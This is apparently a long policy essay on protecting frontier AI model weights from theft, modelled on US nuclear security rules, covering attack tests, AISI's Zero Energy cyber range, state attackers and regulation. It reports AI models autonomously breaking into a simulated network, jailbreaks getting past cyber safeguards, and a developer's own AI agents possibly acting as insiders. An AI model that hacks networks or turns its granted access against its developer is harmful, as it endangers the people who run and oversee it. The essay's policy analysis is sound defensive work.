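Builders who know every machine on a small network and try hard to secure it can still miss ways to break in, as a recent British test showed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to measure how well models can hack. It spent five months on the network with help from a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for the models to find, but this one had none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models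 broke in on every run they completed. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems that were meant to be inaccessible at the start.

Testers usually handle this by assuming that a flaw exists and starting the attacking team on a machine it could have reached that way. The referee's choice of machine can decide the result, but a small system has few to choose from. If only five machines can access the weights, the referee can suppose that the attackers control any one or two of them, which makes 15 starting positions. A developer could try all 15, and the list would serve much the same purpose as a plant's target sets. A network of 10,000 machines has about 50 million such positions, so the referee can only sample them.

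Some of the 15 attacks will succeed, because a team that controls a machine holding readable weights already has the weights. The developer then knows which machines it must keep attackers from controlling. For each of the other machines, a pass supports the claim that even if attackers control it, they can't get the weights out in four months.

AISI accidentally ran a test of this kind when its mistake with the router put the models in what its researchers called a position of "assumed compromise" (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The researchers plan to run the next version from both outside and inside the network, which will show how much of the models' success depended on the head start.

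### How much a run of passes proves

According to Holt and Andrews' figures, mock attackers succeeded in 10 of roughly 408 attacks on nuclear plants between 2004 and 2010, or about 2.5%. No AI developer will have that many test results for a very long time. Suppose a developer has taken ten tests and passed them all.

Its observed failure rate is zero, but a defence that fails fairly often can still get through ten tests by luck. If the attackers had a 26% chance of winning each time, the developer would pass all ten about 5% of the time, because 0.74 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.05. If their chance were any higher, ten passes would be less likely still. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 26%. For *n* tests without a loss, the general formula is:

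**Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)**

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A developer that wanted to claim a failure rate below 5% would need to pass 59 tests without failing any. If each test took four months and $1 million, as in the worked example, running all 59 one after another would take almost 20 years and cost $59 million. By then, the network would have changed so much that the early results would no longer apply to it.

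The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the same team attacks ten times using the same methods, the ten results may provide little more evidence than one. The nuclear results have the same problem, since the attacks in one inspection targeted the same plant and tested the same defensive plan.

Neither the 2.5% nor the 26% is the chance that a real attack would succeed. Estimating that chance would require tests drawn at random from the attacks that real enemies will make, and nobody can do that. The NRC's figure is also an average, and sites could differ widely. If 60 of the 65 sites never lost a test and the other five lost a third of the time, the average would still be about 2.5%, but terrorists who could identify the weak sites would have a one in three chance of success.

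Real attackers can choose their moment too. A developer might stop 99% of attempts on 360 days of the year but only half on the other five, when it is moving models to a new data centre. It would fail a test on a random day less than 2% of the time. A thief who has been reading the staff's email for months will wait for the move, and then has a 50% chance of success.

Tests can also overstate how often defenses would fail in a real attack, because a team that receives a login on the first day may win a test that it would have lost if it had started outside the network. The chance that somebody steals the weights this year also depends on how many groups try, which a mock attack doesn't measure.

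A loss is easier to interpret than a pass. It proves that a route to the weights existed on that day, and the developer can then close that route. As the first row of the table shows, a single pass is consistent with almost any failure rate. This is a good reason to judge a testing programme by what it finds rather than by how often the developer wins.

Developers can get firmer numbers by testing parts of the defence separately. Staging a suspicious transfer to see whether anybody responds takes few resources, and 299 of these in a year is less than one a day. If the staff dealt with all 299 in time, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 1%. That bound would apply only to thefts that set off the alarm, which good attackers will try to avoid.

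### Attackers with strong models

RAND's 2024 attacker classes depend heavily on how many skilled people an operation has. AI models have since become good enough at hacking that this number is a less reliable guide to what an operation can do.

The clearest evidence comes from Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks.

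The table's arithmetic also applies to attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra won twelve times out of twelve, so its success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. As with the developer's ten passes, the figure applies to the test and can't be assumed to hold for other networks.

There are several reasons to expect lower rates elsewhere. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no human or AI to respond to an attack. One of Windows' defences for stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and the models had their accidental head start. But AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or human steering could improve the results, and it calls its findings a floor. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that the simulated network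 may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC also warned that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, is more reassuring about the older of the two models. Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws, but it didn't succeed against "fully hardened targets". It scored 52% on tasks that involve avoiding detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular has commercial reasons both to raise the alarm and to reassure its customers. But if the detection result is right, Astra has improved mostly at breaking through defences and much less at staying hidden, so a developer with good alarms and a night shift that responds quickly is better placed than Zero Energy was.

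The $10,000 budget of a lone OC2 attacker would pay for 59 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. With an unrestricted copy of the model, such an attacker probably now belongs with the ten professionals of OC3 in hacking ability, at least against a network that nobody is monitoring. This is a judgement, because AISI doesn't appear to have given ten professionals the same task.

The case for moving anyone into OC4 on this evidence is much weaker. A model might write a persuasive message to a developer's engineer, but it can't give a criminal a state's legal protection or access to the communications it intercepts. But the top classes may be losing one possible advantage, a large stock of undiscovered software flaws. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can find such flaws in many hardened real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra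 that rating, and AISI said its own results supported the rating, so anyone who can use the model without restrictions may be able to build their own stock.

For now, most small groups can't use the most capable AI models for hacking. OpenAI screens requests and monitors accounts. In its own tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though a patient attacker could still make use of the other 8.5%. Open-weight models are the larger problem, because anyone can download them and train away their refusals. Through most of 2025, by AISI's measurements, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, now puts the lag at four to six months and expects open models with similar hacking skills during 2027, Help Net Security reports. A group that stole the weights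 of a model with those skills wouldn't have to wait, and could use them to attack another developer.

Being able to afford many attempts matters as much as skill. If each of those 59 runs had only a 2% chance of succeeding against a well-defended developer, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 70%. The runs wouldn't be entirely independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and the developer would tighten its defences after the first few failures. Still, a mock attack that allows the team one careful attempt no longer represents what a small group can afford to do.

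Evidence from real attacks suggests that attackers have so far been using the same methods more often. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes the NCSC's report for the year to August 2026, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or misused accounts. The NCSC has since received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

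A developer's own AI agents may also act as insiders, because developers increasingly give them access to code and equipment.

### How quickly the profile goes out of date

The NRC took about 15 years to add a vehicle bomb to its first DBT and another nine to make the next large revision. Those revisions were late but not obsolete, because truck bombs and rifles change slowly. An attacker profile that includes AI would be out of date much sooner.

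AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks, measured in human expert time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that the next two leading models were well above even that trend. Over the three years between nuclear exercises, task length would grow about 23-fold at the slower rate and about 200-fold at the faster one.

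The 200 can't be taken literally, because AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Some models completed nearly all of them, so AISI could no longer measure how much further they could go. Longer tasks also don't translate directly into more thefts. But there is little doubt that the models' capabilities are growing. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI wrote in December that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow down. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include RAND's classes.

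The profile would fall well behind even if it were revised yearly, since the length of the tasks would grow almost sixfold between revisions at the faster rate. A regulator could instead write a profile that gives the attackers, say, ten people, four months and the strongest model that anyone can download on the day the test begins. The commissioners then wouldn't need to vote each time a new model came out.

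This would make the profile much less useful to the defender, who can plan and budget for a fixed one. A developer can change its passwords in a week, but it needs years to build an isolated data centre, and it can't design one against a model that doesn't exist yet. The regulator could split the profile to address this. For buildings and hardware, it would set a deliberately pessimistic estimate of what attackers could do several years ahead. Tests would use current tools, and each result would be recorded with its date and the model the attackers used, so that anyone reading it a year later could see how far the tools had advanced.

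## Who must defend against a state attacker

Anyone who writes an attacker profile also has to decide where the company's duty ends and the government's begins. In American nuclear law, NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), codified at 10 CFR 50.13, exempts companies applying to build or run a reactor from providing measures specifically against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The exemption also covers applicants for newer kinds of licence.

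RAND's two highest attacker classes, OC4 and OC5, consist largely of state operations. If AI developers had an exemption like the nuclear industry's, their duty to defend might end roughly where SL4 begins.

### The Turkey Point case

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected that Cuba might bomb them. According to Judge McGowan's opinion in *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), Siegel argued that Cuba was close and had an unstable leader. He also argued that the licensing decision should consider the danger between 1970 and 2011, when the company expected to run the reactors, rather than the danger in 1967.

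The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors before the NRC, refused to let Siegel question the company about enemy attack. During the case, it turned its established practice into the rule that is now 10 CFR 50.13. It reasoned that a civilian company couldn't predict how an enemy would attack or design a defence against it, and that the country had always relied on the military for this, so that every citizen shared the burden. It also said that much of the relevant information was secret and that a public hearing was a bad place to discuss the rest. The Commission added that a reactor's massive containment might help in an attack, though that wasn't its purpose.

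The court sided with the Commission without having to decide whether Siegel was right about the threat from Cuba. McGowan wrote that Congress expected an applicant to prove its plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might be able to aim at it in 1984. In his view, the Commission had in effect decided that such a burden would stifle civilian nuclear power, and Congress had left that decision to the Commission.

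### What private guards can be expected to stop

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a second limit based on what attackers can do rather than who sent them. In its 2007 notice, it described the design basis threat (DBT) as the largest adversary against which private guards can reasonably be expected to defend. Part of the reason is that guards can generally carry only weapons that civilians can legally own. Congress had recently let the NRC authorise some stronger weapons, but the most powerful are still reserved for the military and the police. The NRC thought it unreasonable to require guards to defend against an attacker they could defeat only with weapons they aren't allowed to have.

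The NRC insisted that the two limits are different. The DBT describes a range of capabilities, regardless of the attackers' nationality or sponsor. On this reading, a licensee can't excuse a defeat by showing that a foreign government had paid the attackers, if they were no more capable than the DBT describes. The NRC could also strengthen the DBT if guards gained better weapons, without conflicting with 10 CFR 50.13.

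Critics replied that "reasonably" was too unclear to show where the licensee's job stopped. They suspected that the limit was based on cost, which the law doesn't let the NRC consider when it decides how much protection is adequate. Some argued that if private guards couldn't handle a threat, the government should take over the guarding. The industry said that any threat beyond the DBT was a matter for national defence.

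The NRC agreed that it couldn't consider cost at that stage and denied having done so. It said a fixed boundary between the responsibilities of licensees and the government was neither possible nor desirable, because it wanted licensees and government bodies to plan together. It expected guards who met stronger attackers to keep fighting, though less effectively. It also opposed putting federal guards in the plants, because two groups with different bosses would then share responsibility for the reactor's safety during an attack. These are sensible points about running a plant, but they don't resolve the critics' worry, because without a clear boundary each side can assume that the other has prepared for attacks that fall between their responsibilities.

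Aircraft were the hardest case, and the NRC left them out of the DBT. About 820 of the comments on the draft rule asked for steel shields or something similar. The NRC answered that stopping an airliner takes weapons such as air defence missiles, and that someone would have to identify the aircraft as hostile, get permission to fire in time and consider the damage to the surrounding community. It therefore required licensees only to limit the damage, for example by planning how to keep the core cool after a fire had destroyed a large part of the plant.

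The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the Californian group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and the state of New York challenged the rule. According to Public Citizen, an earlier lawsuit by the two groups had ended when the NRC agreed to hold a public rulemaking. *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Judge Hall, 2009) records the three challengers' claim that the NRC had acted arbitrarily and unlawfully by leaving out air attack. Their brief also challenged the "reasonableness" limit itself.

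The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge in July 2009. According to ELR's summary of the case, *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), Congress had told the NRC to "consider" air attacks, and the NRC had done so before deciding that they lay outside the rule. Courthouse News reported the ruling's central point, that "adequate protection" doesn't mean "absolute protection". Judge Thomas dissented in part.

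The argument about weapons explains why the NRC doesn't ask a power company to run a missile battery, but not why it rejected steel shields, which are passive structures that a company could lawfully build. The NRC rejected the shields because it judged that the measures for limiting damage were already sufficient. So even in the nuclear system, the claim that a private company doesn't need to provide a defense is separate from the claim that it can't, and needs its own evidence.

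### Plants that can call for help

A newer NRC rule lets some licensees rely on police or other outside armed responders to intercept and defeat attackers, either alongside their own guards or instead of them. The rule is *Technology-inclusive requirements for physical protection* (2026), codified at 10 CFR 73.100.

Only plants licensed under Part 53, a new set of regulations for reactors of any design, can use the rule. The older security rules suited large water-cooled reactors, and NRC staff wanted less prescriptive rules for other reactors, according to the NRC's draft *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Requirements for Physical Protection of Licensed Activities* (2024). The NRC (2026) published Part 53 on 30 March 2026 and amended it in April, and 10 CFR 73.100 was in force by May. No reactor appears to be running under it yet.

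A licensee that relies on outside responders must still detect the attack, work out what is happening, and delay the attackers until help arrives. It must also give the responders information about the plant, offer them regular training, and describe their role in enough detail for the NRC to judge the plan. If the responders can't come, the licensee needs a substitute that protects the plant equally well. Police officers don't have to meet the training standards for plant guards, but the licensee must include them when it tests its defences.

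Police usually take longer to arrive than on-site guards, so a plant that relies on police needs doors and walls that delay attackers for longer. The licensee has handed the armed response to the police but remains responsible for the outcome, up to the limit of the design basis threat (DBT).

An AI developer could have a similar duty to detect a state's attack and slow it down until a government team could help. A cap on outgoing data would slow the theft. If a thief needed 93 days to copy the weights, as in the earlier one-megabit example, and the government's experts needed a week to find and remove the intruder, the developer would have 86 days to notice the theft and call them. But a thief who wanted only a tenth of the file would finish in just over nine days, leaving the developer about two days to make that call. A larger problem is that no American agency appears to have the job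 of reaching an AI developer in time to stop a theft, whereas a nuclear plant can name its local police force in its plan.

### Is spying different from war?

An obvious objection to exempting AI developers is that states spy all the time but rarely bomb power stations. A Cuban air raid on Florida would have been an act of war, and the air force would have responded whether or not the plant had its own defences. When a state copies a file, the military usually doesn't respond. The nuclear exemption therefore excuses plants from defending against a rare attack that the military already prepares for, while the same exemption for AI would excuse developers from defending against one of the likelier serious attacks and leave nobody else to do it.

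There is good evidence that state espionage is routine. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau was opening a new investigation into Chinese espionage every 12 hours. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, lists Chinese break-ins at Microsoft, the State Department and American telecoms companies.

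Most of this concerns targets other than AI developers. The same article's AI cases are smaller. Someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Neither case shows a state stealing a leading model's weights, although a successful theft might well stay hidden.

The wording of 10 CFR 50.13 also fits espionage badly. It covers "attacks and destructive acts" by an enemy, but copying a file destroys nothing, and a rival state in peacetime isn't obviously an enemy in the legal sense.

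The Atomic Energy Commission's reasons apply only partly to AI developers. Much information about how states attack is still secret, and a company still can't predict everything a state might try. But a developer can lawfully build or buy most of the defences it needs, whereas a power company can't buy an air defence missile. A developer can encrypt its weights, isolate its network and cap its outgoing data as strictly as it likes. It can't, however, tap a foreign spy agency's communications, check job applicants against secret files, or break into its attackers' machines.

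The reply has weaknesses too. States do attack nuclear sites without going to war. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010. RAND also estimates that only OC4 operations are routine, while OC5 operations are rare. Requiring a private company to defeat an OC5 operation alone looks much more like requiring it to shoot down bombers. The Cipher Brief reports that some experts think nobody can currently use commercial products to defend an internet-connected system against states.

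Dividing the work by task therefore makes more sense than exempting developers from a class of attacker. A developer would have to do whatever a company lawfully and practically can, even if the thief works for a government, and the government would do what only it can do. The NRC reached a similar arrangement for attacks by aircraft, where the military tries to stop the plane and the licensee limits the damage.

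### Proposals for sharing the work

The most detailed plan is *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 report. It proposes a two- to three-year national programme led by the White House, with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments taking part. The aim is what Nevo calls optionality. The United States would now develop the means to reach SL5 and decide later which models need it, because a country that waited until it was sure it needed SL5 would still be years away from having it.

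Under the plan, the National Security Agency (NSA) would teach developers its methods for finding flaws in software, and the Pentagon's research agency would fund methods for rewriting insecure programs and proving important ones correct. The government would also release some of its techniques for making hardware resist tampering, which it has so far kept partly secret. Officials would trace where every component of an AI system comes from, and might keep a reserve of the most critical ones, as the country does with oil.

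Nevo also wants the government to build data centres, since he thinks nobody else will build one that can stop a top-priority state operation. The government would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train large new ones. In an emergency, a pilot site could also house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. The full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and companies would help run them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo also proposes quarterly mock attacks by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA, because nobody can hire OC5 testers commercially.

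Sharing intelligence would cost much less. A developer that knows how a foreign intelligence service is currently breaking into networks can check its own for signs of the same methods. Nevo proposes that intelligence agencies issue regular and emergency warnings and speed up clearances for the people who need to read them. The Cipher Brief recommends naming AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with one federal agency in charge of helping it and a centre where companies could exchange warnings. It bases this proposal on a Department of Energy programme that does the same for electricity companies. It also recommends that officials learn more about developers' unreleased models, since Chinese hackers could otherwise know more about them than the American government does.

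A developer could decide that acting on these warnings was too expensive, whereas the NRC turns intelligence into a DBT that every plant must defend against.

Staff vetting has a closer nuclear precedent. NRC rules already require background screening, including criminal history checks, for anyone who can enter sensitive parts of a plant unescorted. Nevo cites those rules as a model for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, and notes that developers might need exceptions from employment law. Arnold goes further and would require federal clearances for people who work on the riskiest models. A competent spy may have no criminal record, but a check against intelligence files, which a company can't run itself, could still flag them. But American clearances are normally open only to citizens, and many AI researchers aren't citizens, so a strict rule would exclude some of the people who build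 the models.

A government can also try to deter theft by threatening to punish the state responsible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state values a stolen model at $5 billion and would lose $12 billion to sanctions if the United States could prove the theft. With a 25% chance of proof, the expected penalty is $3 billion and stealing is still worthwhile, but a 50% chance raises the penalty to $6 billion, which is more than the model is worth to that state. Deterrence also depends on the developer's alarms and records, because a government can't punish a theft that nobody noticed. A threat of heavy punishment may also be unconvincing from a government that itself spies on other countries. Arnold thinks that indictments come too late, since the spies have already got in.

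The most recent contribution, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, 30 November 2026), argues that the federal government must treat the security of leading developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The nuclear example suggests that the choice is less stark. The government has treated the security of nuclear power plants as a national concern for decades, yet the owners still hire the guards and pay for the fences. Calling AI developers' security a national responsibility therefore doesn't settle who does the work, who pays for it or who answers for a failure.

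### Cost, secrecy and control

Full-scale secure data centres would cost many times the $1.2 billion or so that the nuclear industry says it spent on security improvements in the first few years after September 11. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a secure data centre would also do useful computing that somebody would have paid for anyway. Taxpayers might fairly ask why they should pay to protect the property of some of the world's richest companies. Arnold calls the spending a "strategic co-investment", which is a better answer if the public gets something in return, such as a say in how well the company protects itself.

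Public money also gives developers a reason to argue for a smaller duty. If the government pays for everything beyond what a company can reasonably do, the company saves money on each measure it can shift to the government. The nuclear industry made a similar argument about the DBT when it told the NRC that only an enemy state would use certain weapons. For each measure, a regulator would have to ask whether the developer can't provide it or would just prefer not to.

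Security can also slow research. Arnold reports that advocates of light regulation would rather let American companies innovate faster and use export controls to hold China back. Nevo accepts that speed and security conflict, but argues that preparing the tools slows nobody down until they are used. That is probably true of research into safer chips, but it is less true of the whole programme, which would need time from the same scarce engineers who build and protect today's systems.

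Secrecy is a harder problem because some of it is unavoidable. A developer can't use a warning about a foreign spy operation once newspapers have published it. Arnold, who has written a book about the harms of excessive government secrecy, would still treat the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Scientists outside the secrecy system then couldn't check claims about those models, and researchers inside it couldn't publish their work.

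American policy is already moving in this direction. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which the NSA's director uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models" (National Law Review, *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, 2026). In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) that the administration still hadn't published its framework for AI models, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The NRC also keeps secret the details of the attackers that plants must defend against, but anyone can read its rule and see which plants it applies to.

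Government protection may also turn into government control. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects states to bring powerful AI under their authority, as they did with earlier weapons. He accepts that the dangers are real, but fears that this will put the most advanced systems in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He wants security measures that distribute some of the power instead of only concentrating it.

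The government can already exert a good deal of control without owning data centres. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes this to the US government rather than a technical or business problem. If the models had been running in a government-owned data centre, officials would also have controlled the doors and the power supply.

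The proposals differ greatly in how much control they would transfer to the government. A developer that receives a warning about a foreign spy operation keeps all its authority over its models. Federal clearances would give officials some influence over whom it employs, and a state secrets rule would give them influence over what its researchers may publish. Government-owned data centres would transfer the most control, but they are also the part of Nevo's plan that companies are least likely to replace with their own alternative.

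## Who could require the test and punish failure

A nuclear plant's owner can't refuse a force-on-force exercise, because the NRC could take away its licence to run the plant. No American agency has comparable power over an AI developer. Federal officials have shown that they can cut off access to a model at short notice, and some laws make developers explain how they protect their weights. But no law in the United States or the European Union appears to require that a developer's security be tested with a live attack.

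### What makes the nuclear test binding

Nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without an NRC licence, and a reactor that isn't running earns nothing. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour would take in $960,000 a day, so a three-month shutdown would cost its owner about $86 million in sales. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant because control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

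Fines are small by comparison. The Atomic Energy Act capped them at $100,000 per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have raised the cap to more than $300,000. The $65,000 fine that the NRC proposed in 2009 over Peach Bottom's inattentive guards is less than two hours' sales for the reactor in the example. An owner that worried only about fines might simply pay them.

The NRC's resident inspectors watch the plant between exercises and can see whether the owner has kept up repairs. Inspectors who work beside the same people for years may start to sympathise with them, so the NRC limits how long they stay at one plant. Inspectors also miss problems, such as the inattentive guards at Peach Bottom in 2007.

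The NRC's security staff hold clearances, so they can compare a plant's defence with the secret details of the DBT. Licensees' fees, rather than taxes, pay for most of the agency's work, including inspections. Owners pay the agency but don't hire the inspector, so they can't switch to a more lenient one. However, the fees give owners a reason to lobby for fewer inspection hours.

### Lessons from other industries

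Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, electricity companies, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They concluded that effective rules need four things: an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run them; clear security requirements; a way to check compliance; and a penalty or lost benefit for companies that don't comply.

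Their cases include failures in each. The electricity industry's reliability body, NERC, ran voluntary standards for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. NERC asked Congress for legal powers and got them in 2005. The chemical programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the agency in charge could no longer enforce it. Before that, the government had gone more than a decade without updating the programme's cybersecurity guidance. The office that protects health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose.

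The payment card industry certified companies using scanning tools, some of which missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. A regulator that relied on similar scans of AI developers could make the same mistake.

Mitch and colleagues found that governments usually regulate security themselves where a failure could be catastrophic, as at nuclear and chemical plants. Governments can be slow to adapt, but industry bodies may set weaker standards, as a review found for the electricity industry's cybersecurity rules.

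The comparison doesn't show that the NRC's methods make nuclear plants more secure than, say, hospitals. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to say which rules work best. They also interviewed few people then working at AI companies.

For AI, they sketch three sets of rules and a fourth option that relies on cooperation:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | How outsiders would test security |
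|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High | Inspections, audits and government penetration tests |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium | Vulnerability scans and outside audits |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | Vulnerability scans and outside audits |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | Government penetration tests for developers that want them |

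The ratings are the researchers' judgements. Under the first approach, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to set and enforce standards, including protection against states. The institute could order repairs, impose rising fines, suspend developers' operations and publish the names of those that failed to comply. Of the four approaches, this is the closest to the nuclear system. Mitch and colleagues don't call it the best choice, because that depends on how much harm one expects from advanced AI.

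### What federal officials can do now

Under Executive Order 14409 (June 2026), the basis for the voluntary scheme of classified hacking tests, the government asks developers for access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency was responsible for working out the procedure (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or disclose whether a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

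The order doesn't create a licence, and it doesn't appear to require developers to secure their weights or undergo an audit. Officials could test a model's hacking skills for a month without learning how easily someone could steal its weights.

The government also has a much blunter power, which is to order a developer to restrict who can use its models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which apparently involved a narrow "jailbreak", or way round a model's safeguards.

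Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, argues that the supposedly voluntary scheme has become compulsory licensing in practice. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get permission. The NRC does almost the opposite, telling every plant what it must withstand and very rarely closing one. Officials who can block a model without publishing a standard have plenty of power over its developer, who still doesn't know which defences to build.

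On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could check how a company protects its weights. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't appear to include a live attack test.

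### State laws and the European AI Act

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. This imposes a security duty, but the developer largely decides how demanding it is. The law requires neither an independent audit nor a mock attack. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The regulator might therefore never learn of a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

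New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new oversight office. It also requires developers to describe their security, but doesn't appear to require an audit or an attack test.

Illinois's SB 315 has become a model for federal proposals. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* describes a June 2026 document in which OpenAI asks for a similar federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI's version includes third-party audits. The Illinois law doesn't appear to require a live attack.

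The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classifies as posing "systemic risk", to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't specify which attackers an adequate defence would stop. It requires adversarial testing of the model's behaviour, but not of the company's defences.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. These powers don't obviously allow it to send a red team into a developer's network. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

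A small fine may not persuade a developer to buy better security. The invented security measure described earlier costs $200 million but saves the developer only $50 million in expected losses, so the developer is $150 million better off without it. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't change that, even if the developer were certain to pay it. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, so a more than 10% chance of paying it would make the measure worth buying. But the Commission would first have to discover that the security was inadequate, which is hard to do from documents.

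### Proposals for stronger powers

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* borrows more openly from nuclear regulation than most proposals. It is an unsigned policy document from November 2026 and has no legal force. It would give NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to agree on a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It is modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

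Under the proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models. It compares them to bank examiners and the staff who oversee nuclear plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether safeguards matched each model's risk and protected the model from theft. They could look only at national security, not at business decisions or what a model is allowed to say.

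The hazard scale would rank models by how much harm they could do, whereas a DBT describes who might attack. A regulator would need both, because an engineer who knows only that a model is very dangerous can't tell whether to prepare for ten criminals or a state. The document also contains little about how to punish an ordinary developer that fails. Its section on penalties concerns AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil liability.

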